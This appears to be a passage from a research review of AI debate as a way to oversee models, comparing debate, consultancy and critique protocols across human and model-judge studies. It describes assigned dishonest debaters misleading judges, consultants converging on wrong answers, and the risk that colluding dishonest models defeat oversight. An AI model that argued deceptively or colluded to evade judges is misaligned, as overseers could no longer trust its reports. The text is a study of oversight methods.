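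Poorly written counter-arguments don't explain the result. Parrish and colleagues checked the counter-arguments for four randomly chosen stories and found that 90% of those defending the correct answer, and 85% of those defending the wrong one, clearly responded to the opposing argument. Raters also gave them average quality scores above 7 out of 10.

The trouble may be that both sides got to attack. In the question about the alien ship, the writer attacking the bounty-hunter answer found a highly relevant line, in which the ship tells its passengers that its masters only want to question and examine them. But the writer attacking the correct answer called the argument for it deceptive and quoted a line that compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare. Neither side had a chance to reply, and a judge who can't tell which attack is sound gains little from reading both.

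The experiment was a weak test of rebuttal in other ways. It used only 16 judges, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Parrish and colleagues had picked these judges from a pilot group of 32 because they were the most accurate once they could see the story. They were therefore good at finding answers themselves and probably needed the arguments less than most people would.

The judges also had plenty of time to look at the story. They had up to five minutes for each of two judgments, or ten minutes in all, which is half the time Bowman estimated for reading a whole story. In the pilot, the judges who went on to the main study typically spent only about two minutes with the story after reading both rounds of arguments. A counter-argument that exposes a misleading quotation helps a judge less when the judge can click on the quotation and read the lines around it.

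The single exchange also lacked the deterrent of an expected reply. The original writers had prepared their arguments for a study without replies, and the writers of the counter-arguments knew they would have the last word. The study therefore measured what a critique adds for a judge who can partly check the source, but not how people argue when they expect an answer.

Some of the questions may not have suited debate. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when one answer was plainly false, the writer defending the correct answer could rely on facts from the story. On questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, both answers could be defensible and the arguments were more evenly matched. They suspected that these questions made the task especially difficult, which fits Barnes's worry about implied meaning. In a note added to his post, Bowman said that the group remained broadly optimistic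 about debate, but not about using it for this task with so little time and discussion.

### Debaters who could answer back

Michael and colleagues still used QuALITY but changed most other parts of the experiment. Judges saw only the quotations that debaters chose to reveal, and the debate continued until the judge stopped it. Between rounds, judges could ask questions, request more of a quotation, or tell a debater what still needed proving. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging, and included 12 members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers.

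Judges reported a probability for each answer and scored log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is their final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25, while ending at 90% on the wrong answer would score about −3.4. The rule rewards honest probabilities, and the small penalty for continuing discourages judges from having the debaters quote the entire story.

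Judges reached the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Debate had an average score of −0.89 and was the only format that scored better than reporting 50% confidence and stopping immediately. Consultancy averaged −1.24, partly because the scoring rule heavily penalizes overconfident mistakes.

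The difference in accuracy is statistically fragile. Its p-value is 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487. The percentages correspond to 130 debates and 71 consultancies judged correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 0 to 21 points. If judges had got one more debate wrong, the original p-value would have been about 0.06.

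Michael and colleagues published several transcripts that they chose because they were interesting, including one about a story called "The Cool War". The debate is over why a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the wrong answer quotes Pashkov saying that his side welcomes any disturbance close to the United States. After the opening statements, the judge gives the correct answer only a 30% chance.

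The honest debater objects that the opponent's quotations prove only that the sale took place, and the judge moves to 60%. In the next round, the honest debater points out that the conversation happens before Pashkov betrays the Cubans, and quotes a passage in which he leaves their invoice in a stolen car. The judge ends at 99%, noting that the opponent hasn't contested any of this evidence. The judge uses both an explicit refutation and the opponent's silence, as the theory of debate says a judge should.

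In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant defending the wrong answer quoted the passage where Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge also learned that the police had arrested the Cubans, but nobody connected the two facts, and the judge ended with 60% confidence in the wrong answer. The judge needed to see the line about the stolen car and to hear why it mattered. The debate provided both, so even this favourable example doesn't show how much of the benefit came from rebuttal and how much from having a second person choose quotations.

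### The debates that judges got wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed every wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, sometimes giving one case several labels. Their percentages are based on just 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| What went wrong | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side didn't present important evidence when needed | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
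| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| The dishonest side played on a false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| The judge stopped immediately after switching sides | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 13 (52%) |

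Three of the labels concern missing replies. In five debates, the honest debater failed to respond to the opponent. In six, the judge decided after the simultaneous openings, before either debater had replied to the other. In two more, the judge changed their mind and stopped before either debater could address the new reasoning. If these last eight debates, which judges stopped too early, had all been judged correctly, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%.

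In one of these, on a story called "The Avenger", the question was whether a supremely logical man feels torn about killing someone in the opening scene. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear on the killer's cheek. The opponent quoted the killer calling himself a being of logic who doesn't comprehend emotions. The judge ended the debate there, assigning 70% to the wrong answer and complaining that the honest debater had relied on early information. The honest debater could have replied that the question was about the opening scene and that the tear contradicted what the killer said about himself.

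These labels are suggestive, but Michael and colleagues reviewed only the wrong verdicts. They don't report how many correct verdicts came after one round, or in debates where the honest side never responded. If a quarter of the correct verdicts came after one round too, stopping early would have done no harm on average. With only five or six cases in a category, labelling a few differently would also change the percentages a lot.

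The consultancy errors suggest that an opponent also helps by presenting evidence the judge would otherwise miss. In 13 of the 25 errors, the judge never obtained the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent could have quoted that evidence in an opening statement without rebutting anything. Much of debate's advantage might therefore remain if the judge only read two independent arguments.

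Judges in debates did better than judges in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so a debater needs less evidence to support it. Two opponents may also choose more useful passages than one consultant does. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

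Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model, as a debater. Judges rated how well debaters engaged with the other side, from 1 (ignored the opponent) to 5 (addressed every argument). GPT-4 averaged 1.6 and human debaters 2.5. Judges were right in 78% of the GPT-4 debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate had no advantage when the debaters hardly engaged. In a debate about "The Cool War", two copies of GPT-4 argued for seven rounds, largely over the same quotations, before the judge called the debate circular and ended it, giving the correct answer a 65% probability.

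GPT-4 was weak at more than rebuttal, so its results don't show that debate works only when debaters respond to each other. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, so its consultancies were unusually easy to judge. These results describe a model from 2023, and even the human debaters scored below the middle of the scale.

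### Why the comparison can't isolate rebuttal

Arguments did not help judges when nobody could reply or when each side could reply once, but debate beat consultancy when the exchange was open-ended. This fits the idea that judges need rebuttal. Michael and colleagues list rebuttal among the likely reasons their result differed, arguing that debaters have less reason to lie when they might always face another round. They also list the judge's questions and the hidden text, and the studies differed in other ways too.

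| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only what debaters quoted |
| People arguing | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Replies | None | One critique of each argument | Open-ended |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
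| Baseline | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | Consultancy |

The two groups used different baselines, and neither tested its arguments against the other's. Two independent arguments might also have beaten consultancy, and an open-ended debate might have added little for judges who already had quotations from both sides.

Hiding the text could also have produced the change without any help from rebuttal, because judges who can search the story have less need of arguments, rebutted or not. Comparing the accuracy figures directly doesn't settle this, because the questions and judges also differed. Judging skill clearly mattered, since the two best judges in the third experiment were right in all 36 debates they judged, while the others were right in about 80% of theirs.

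A later experiment makes the judge's questions a less likely explanation for debate's advantage. Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judge, but they used language models as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, about the same gap as before. They were just as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters. The advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on the judge taking part or on an open-ended number of rounds. All of these debates included replies, though, so the result doesn't show what would happen without them.

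In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called the human result evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models are strong enough, but cautioned that it came from a single domain. Carro and colleagues have since found that debate helped human judges assess scientific and technological claims with no text hidden. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but they didn't test debates without replies either.

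To isolate the effect of rebuttal, an experimenter would have to keep the hidden text, the debaters and the total length the same, and vary only whether the debaters could read each other's speeches. Half the judges would read two long independent arguments, and the other half would read an exchange with the same number of words and quotations. Telling some debaters to expect a reply that never comes would separate the deterrent effect of expecting a reply from the effect of the reply. None of these studies ran this experiment with human judges, though later experiments with model judges on the same questions come closer.

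## Model judges with and without rebuttal rounds

Language models are cheap to use as judges, so researchers can run thousands of debates and change one feature at a time. Three teams have tested whether later rounds make these judges more accurate, and none found that they did. Two of the teams cut the debate back to a pair of independent arguments, but the third kept a critique and removed only the speeches after it.

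### Stopping after one round

Khan and colleagues hid the story from their model judges, as they had from their human judges. The models were right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. Each debate had three rounds, the fewest that let debaters open, criticise the opposing case and then defend their own.

Khan and colleagues also ran debates of up to six rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed high throughout, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 became much less accurate after the second round. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. Khan and colleagues suspect that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on, partly because the honest debater doesn't find the best quotations. But when GPT-4 Turbo rated candidate arguments for each round, it found the dishonest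 debater's arguments less convincing in later rounds. Weaker judges may instead have had trouble following a longer exchange.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also compared three-round debates with one-round debates, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. They found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy. Their debaters normally wrote at the same time and defended assigned answers, so a one-round debate was just two independent arguments, without the critiques and replies of a full exchange.

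Turn order made no significant difference either. In a three-round debate, both sides can criticise each other whether they speak together or in sequence, so this result is limited evidence about the effect of rebuttal. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns because they had found in earlier work that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

Letting a model judge question the debaters didn't help, and in the experiments by Khan and colleagues it slightly lowered accuracy for every judge. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran their code on 40 questions, without the step that selects the most persuasive arguments. The judge answered 33 correctly after an ordinary debate and 30 after one in which it could question the debaters, a difference that could easily be chance. It answered 16 correctly without help. With consultancy, the judge averaged 65%, answering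 39 correctly when the consultant defended the right answer and 13 when the consultant defended the wrong one.

### What hidden text adds

Evidence seems to account for most of debate's benefit when the judge can't see the text. When Khan and colleagues let debaters quote the story but not argue, judges were much more accurate than in ordinary debates, because argument mostly helped the debater with the wrong answer. Judges were least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, since a dishonest debater could then invent a version of the story that the judge couldn't check. Human judges in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study also did slightly better with quotations alone.

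Human judges' mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates fit this. In 67% of the debates the judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% the honest debater hadn't responded adequately to the opponent, though a debate could have both problems. Like Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues examined only the wrong verdicts, so the same caution applies.

Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debates about a hidden article made all the judges except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than they were unaided. The judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate and did not significantly change Gemini Pro 1.0's accuracy. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies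 of itself, was less accurate with debate than without it.

Results for newer judges vary just as much. With no text hidden, Carro and colleagues found that three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and it was about as low after consultancy. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

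Differences in the judges' starting accuracy probably explain some of this. A judge who hasn't seen the story is close to guessing, so one good quotation can help a lot. A judge who is already right 85% of the time makes few mistakes for an honest debater to fix, and has many more correct answers that a persuasive opponent could overturn.

### Keeping the critique and removing the replies

Elasky and colleagues removed rebuttals in a different way. A critic reads the proposer's solution and decides whether to agree with it. The two then speak for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In opening-only debate, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening.

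Each version has a counterpart without a critic. In full consultancy, the proposer writes the solution and then argues for it, while in opening-only consultancy, the judge sees only the solution. The solution is the same in all four conditions, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the speeches.

The debaters and judges could all see the problems. Three debater-judge pairs worked on 976 programming problems, where a correct program must pass hidden tests. Two pairs worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and use it to produce a new grid exactly. In every pair, the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge. The gap was widest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%.

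Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because judges in consultancy tend to approve too many solutions. For the verdict "incorrect", precision (P) is the share of "incorrect" verdicts that are right, and recall (R) is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge catches. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "incorrect" and "correct". If 74% of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.42, or 42 points.

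| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate minus full consultancy | Critic's opening added to the solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | +18.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

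Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, though the size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge a simpler prompt, the judge scored higher with consultancy, and debate's lead over consultancy halved to 7.3 points. For the last two pairs, they could rule out only gains of more than about three to five points.

Macro-F1 may slightly overstate the benefit of debate. In the example above, a judge that approved half the solutions at random would score 47, five points more than the judge that approved everything, though it would be no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. But accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points on the first three pairs, so debate did more than balance the verdicts.

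On those three pairs, full debate and opening-only debate led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases, so the later speeches could have changed accuracy by at most six points. The differences in macro-F1 were too small to distinguish from chance. On the code problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 84.6 with the critic's opening alone and 83.3 with the full debate.

Some of the changed verdicts were mistakes. Elasky and colleagues looked at code problems where the proposer and critic were both right, but the judge approved the solution after the opening and rejected it after the full debate. The judge tended to invent a counterexample, often with an arithmetic error, and rely on it rather than on either debater. Its original prompt had told it to be sceptical and check everything itself.

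The same team later tried competition mathematics, which they had earlier called a poor testbed because a solution's final answer doesn't always match its reasoning. Full debate scored two points higher than opening-only debate with one pair of models, two points lower with another, and five points lower with the weakest pair.

This result is only about replies to a critique, because the opening is already a critique whenever the critic disagrees, as in the version of the bridge dispute where Ben speaks only as Ana's critic. It therefore doesn't show that judges can do without refutation.

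Elasky and colleagues also have some evidence that a critique is better than an independent argument. On the code problems, they replaced the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first consultant's. With the larger Qwen pair, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points over one consultant, a statistically insignificant gain and far smaller than the gain from debate. With the smaller pair, it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points. They call this test preliminary. Two consultants working separately may well reach the same answer, which gives the judge no disagreement to learn from.

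The critic sometimes helped by agreeing that a solution was correct. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged solutions alone, it rejected many correct ones. When it also saw the critic's opening, it approved 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions and about 9 points more of the incorrect ones. Most of the benefit for this pair came from the critic's support for good solutions, not from refutation.

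### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the pairs that benefited from those that didn't. The critic has to tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. The judge also has to check the critic's claims rather than take them on trust and summarise them.

The first condition is different from the debater being the stronger model, or being better at checking solutions than at writing them. All the debaters were better at checking than at writing, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. In those two pairs, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge at classifying solutions. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better.

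For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by working through an example.

| Judge | Full consultancy | Full debate | Solution alone | Solution and critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
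| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 61% | 25% |

Each percentage could be off by 10 to 13 points, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is far larger. The model mostly stopped checking once it had a critic to rely on.

The first condition might explain the results without the second, because a judge that copied a better critic would improve without checking anything. The judges that benefited ended up within three points of their critics' own scores. The gpt-oss-20B judge checked much less often with a critic present, yet its score barely changed, as expected if it adopted the judgments of an equally good critic. On code problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and only 0.47 when it was wrong, although some of that gap may arise because critics probably make most of their mistakes on harder problems. Showing the judge only the critic's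 "agree" or "disagree", without reasons, would show how much the argument matters, but none of the four conditions tests that.

A critic adds less when the judge is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5. The debate score hardly changed, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3.3. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

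The study covers only five pairs, and both conditions fail in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the first a hypothesis, but it is still useful because anyone planning to use debate can measure the critic and the judge beforehand on problems with known answers.

### Consultants who may concede

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* comes close to the experiment missing from the human studies. It uses model judges and 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, read either a five-turn debate or five turns of argument that each model had written on its own.

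On average, judges were right 57.0% of the time with the independent arguments and 49.2% with debate. They did better with the independent arguments in eight of the twelve combinations of debaters, judge and question set. With debate, they did no better overall than choosing at random between the two answers, and they did worse than chance on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets.

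The critics had different roles in the two protocols, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that a critique helps. The critic in the protocol by Elasky and colleagues can endorse a solution it finds correct, so its choice of side gives the judge evidence. The debaters here had to defend their first answers to the end. The judge saw two capable models attack each other for five turns and had to work out which attacks were sound, on questions it could answer correctly only about 20% of the time on its own.

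In disagreement resolution, the study's main proposal, the two models become consultants with a shared goal of finding the right answer. After each exchange, each consultant identifies a crux, which is the premise, reasoning step or smaller question that their disagreement depends on. It then reassesses its confidence in each answer, keeps its own or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. The process stops when the consultants agree or after five turns, and then the judge answers.

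In the bridge dispute, Ana and Ben might decide that the crux is whether the pier cracked before the flood. If the report dates the cracks to the week after the flood, Ben can concede, and the judge doesn't have to weigh their other arguments. Explicit refutation still matters here, but it has to persuade the opponent rather than the judge.

Judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution, 12.9 points more than with debate. Disagreement resolution differs from debate in the consultants' goal, their freedom to concede, and the added crux step, so the comparison doesn't show that finding the crux caused the gain. A judge who always followed the better consultant's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, but a judge wouldn't know in advance which consultant was better.

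The judge also rarely had to choose between competing answers. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultant with the right answer persuaded the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, when Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o initially disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64% of the time, but after they had talked, the judges were right only 38% of the time. The consultants had often settled on the wrong answer, which the study calls an agreement trap.

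Stronger judges gained nothing from this protocol. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate beat it by about three points for the stronger ones. The researchers think a stronger judge can learn from the conflict itself.

Disagreement resolution assumes that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly. It seems more vulnerable to dishonest models than debate is, although the researchers argue that the two are equally vulnerable. Debate gives each side a reason to expose the other. In disagreement resolution, if two dishonest consultants agree on a false answer, the judge will almost certainly accept it. The protocol may work well for settling honest differences between trustworthy models, but supervisors need debate most when they don't know whether the models are trustworthy.

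### Judges with a few fact checks

A judge that can't read the source might still be able to check a few claims. One small experiment tested this with 106 questions about three invented worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of a world and debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The judge saw only the debate, but it could ask another model whether the description supported a statement, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

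| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The first four rows cover 318 debates each, and the last covers only 39. A few checks made the larger judge worse, and probably the smaller one too.

The checks misled the judges in two ways. Sometimes the judge asked about a true claim in slightly the wrong words. In one debate, it asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, and the checking model wrongly answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. The larger judge mostly made the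 first kind of mistake, and the smaller judge the second.

A reply could have corrected either mistake, but the debaters had finished speaking before the judge made its checks. The honest debater couldn't point out that the penalty had been paid, or that the confirmed fact had no bearing on the question. A round after the checks might help more than an extra round before them, though the experiment didn't test this.

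### What untrained debaters leave out

None of these experiments used models trained specifically to debate. They can measure whether a particular judge is more accurate with a particular transcript, as long as the answer key is right. In an earlier trial on a popular coding benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found that judges apparently approved 90% of the wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone. They traced this to faulty problems and tests. One problem required a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test accepted only a series with one date fewer. Both debaters gave the natural answer and the judge approved it, so the benchmark counted a reasonable verdict as an error.

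For a one-off check, the results support using a solution and a single critique, provided the critic is better than the judge. Adding four more speeches takes more compute and doesn't seem to improve the verdict.

These studies provide much less evidence about how models would argue after being trained to debate, because RLHF had already made the models fairly honest. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which is partly why the researchers chose tempting wrong answers. A concession makes the judge's job easy whether or not anyone has refuted the debater's argument.

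Researchers can imitate training by having a model write several arguments and keeping the most persuasive one. When Khan and colleagues did this with up to 32 candidates, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Kenton and colleagues saw no substantial gain from choosing among four. However, choosing the best of a few arguments can't teach a model a new strategy.

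The critics' behavior is the biggest reason for caution about dropping replies. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, critics mostly erred by approving bad solutions and seldom invented objections to good ones, which left proposers little to answer. A critic rewarded for winning might learn to object to everything, and a judge could then need the proposer's reply to tell real flaws from invented ones. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that extra rounds might become more useful if training taught debaters to use them against their opponents' claims. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, an added reply helped more when the judge was weaker.

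## Disputes between conflicting sources

In most experiments so far, both debaters worked from the same story or problem. But many questions that people might want to settle by debate involve conflicting sources, such as two studies of a drug that disagree. It isn't obvious whether such conflicts make replies more or less useful.

### What a reply can attack

When Ana and Ben argue from the same inspection report, both must accept any verified quotation from it. Ben can't deny that the report contains the line Ana quotes, but he can refute her argument by quoting the next line to restore the context or supply something she left out.

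When two reports contradict each other, quoting more of them doesn't settle the dispute. If Ana cites an engineer who found the north pier sound, and Ben cites a railway inspector who found it cracked, Ben could read out the inspector's whole report and Ana still wouldn't have to accept any of it. To refute her, he has to give the judge a reason to discount the engineer's report. He might argue that the engineer is unreliable, perhaps for having designed the pier and being open to blame for a fault, or that the engineer looked only at the part above the waterline. Ana might object that the inspector visited before a repair, or that a second report Ben cites isn't independent because its writer copied the first. Objections about scope or date can also show that the reports don't conflict. If the pier was sound above the water and cracked below it, both reports are true.

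The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, and it needn't favour the opposite. Suppose an object looks red. A trustworthy witness who says it is white provides a rebutting defeater. Learning that a red light is shining on the object provides an undercutting one, because the object would look red whatever its colour.

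Pollock's "rebutting" differs from rebuttal in debate. Ben's opening case, with its quotation from the inspector, is a rebutting defeater for Ana's case even if he has never read hers. Two independent arguments therefore contain rebutting defeaters. To undercut Ana's evidence, however, Ben has to know or guess what it is.

### Putting numbers on reliability

Suppose the judge starts out thinking the pier is equally likely to have been sound or cracked. The engineer is right about piers 90% of the time and the inspector 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the pier was sound, the chance that the engineer would report it sound and the inspector would report it cracked is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If it was cracked, the chance of the same two reports is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The probability that it was sound is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

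| What the judge knows | Probability that the pier was sound |
|---|---|
| The engineer's report alone, and its reliability | 90% |
| Both reports and their reliabilities | 79% |
| Both reports, but not which writer is more reliable | 50% |
| Both reports, and that the engineer's is no better than chance | 30% |
| The engineer's report, against three independent inspectors | 41% |
| The engineer's report, against one inspector's report and two copies of it | 79% |

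Ben's rebutting evidence lowers the judge's confidence from 90% to 79%. If he can also show that the engineer never went near the pier, so that the engineer's report is no more reliable than a coin toss, the judge's confidence falls to 30%. The last two rows show why it is worth arguing about whether sources are independent. Three inspectors would outweigh the engineer if each had examined the pier, but not if two of them had copied the third.

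Over many disputes like this one, a judge who always sides with the more reliable source is right 79% of the time, and a judge who can't tell the sources apart is right half the time. An argument about reliability can therefore raise or lower the judge's accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. If Ben invents his story about the engineer and the judge believes it, the judge will side with the inspector and be right only 21% of the time, so Ana needs a chance to respond.

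The 50% in the third row also depends on the judge starting with no view. Two reports of unknown but equal merit cancel out, so reading them doesn't change the judge's confidence. A judge who was already 90% sure that the pier was sound would still be 90% sure after reading both.

### Two opposite predictions

One could expect replies to matter more when sources conflict. Debaters have to argue about which source is reliable, and that is hard to do in openings written independently. Ana will praise the engineer and leave out the engineer's reasons for hiding a fault. Ben could mention those reasons, but he wrote his opening without knowing whom she would cite, so the judge reads two confident quotations and has no way to tell which is more reliable.

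The opposite prediction is about as plausible. When two openings quote contradictory reports, the judge can see at once that something is wrong, whereas a line quoted out of context looks like proof until somebody answers it. Replies would then be needed in single-source disputes instead. Judges may also know enough to rank the sources without help, as most people would if one side cited a medical journal and the other an anonymous blog. And attacks on a source's honesty are easy to make, so if each side accuses the other's source of bias and the judge can't check either accusation, the replies may not help.

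The first prediction is probably right when the judge can't rank the sources and the debaters have real evidence about them, and the second when the judge can already rank them. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure how much replies add in both kinds of dispute. Existing studies don't measure this, but some of their results are relevant.

### Debate over contradictory evidence about COVID-19

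In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o debate 121 claims about COVID-19 using sources that contradicted each other. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. For each claim, the researchers searched the web and gave the debaters a mixture of accurate pages and misinformation. The debaters had to give a web address for the evidence they highlighted, but the judges couldn't read the pages themselves.

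The debates had three rounds. Debaters were told to present their case first, then attack the biggest flaws in their opponent's argument, and finally answer their opponent's criticisms. Judges could question the debaters during the debates. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
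|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate ended ten points ahead of consultancy overall, with a gap of 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about five for sceptics. The gap for sceptics could be due to chance.

In the consultancy sessions, judges heard only one side's sources. They were right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the truth, and in about 37% of those where the consultant defended a falsehood. Of the judges who began with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it, only half kept it. An opponent who only quoted an accurate page would probably have helped many of the others keep it too.

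Every debate in the study included replies, so the comparison with consultancy again can't isolate their effect, but the debaters' tactics give a hint. Rahman and colleagues had two models label the persuasive strategies in each transcript, and counted a strategy only when both models found it. By this count, debaters used conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, critical thinking in 25–28%, and attempts to expose inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7–8%. The labels don't match Pollock's categories exactly, but the debaters seem to have relied mostly on rebutting evidence, much of which could have gone into an opening. However, these frequencies don't show how much each tactic moved the judges, and one good undercutting argument may influence them more than several contrary quotations.

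The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, every judge did the consultancy sessions before Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 most thoughtful and articulate of the 68 to judge debates. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful, although they started each session with about the same accuracy. Second, the sources differed in ways a judge could notice. Accurate pages were easy to find, but misinformation often required searching unreliable websites. A judge who trusted the more respectable web address might have done well without reading the arguments.

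Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with model judges and 184 claims about climate change. A consultant helped the judges a lot when it was right and hurt them a lot when it was wrong, while debate produced steadier results. GPT-4o's verdicts still depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. Accuracy is a rough measure on this set, because a judge that believed every claim would have scored 79%.

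### When neither side has a source

Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no sources, so the debaters argued from their own knowledge. They debated ten little-known developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things. The judge had to choose between two sets of assertions, with no quotations that a tool could verify.

Human judges still became more accurate after debate, while the accuracy of those who heard a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But judges gave 53 correct final answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, a nine-point gap that could easily be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen even if every judge had guessed again at random.

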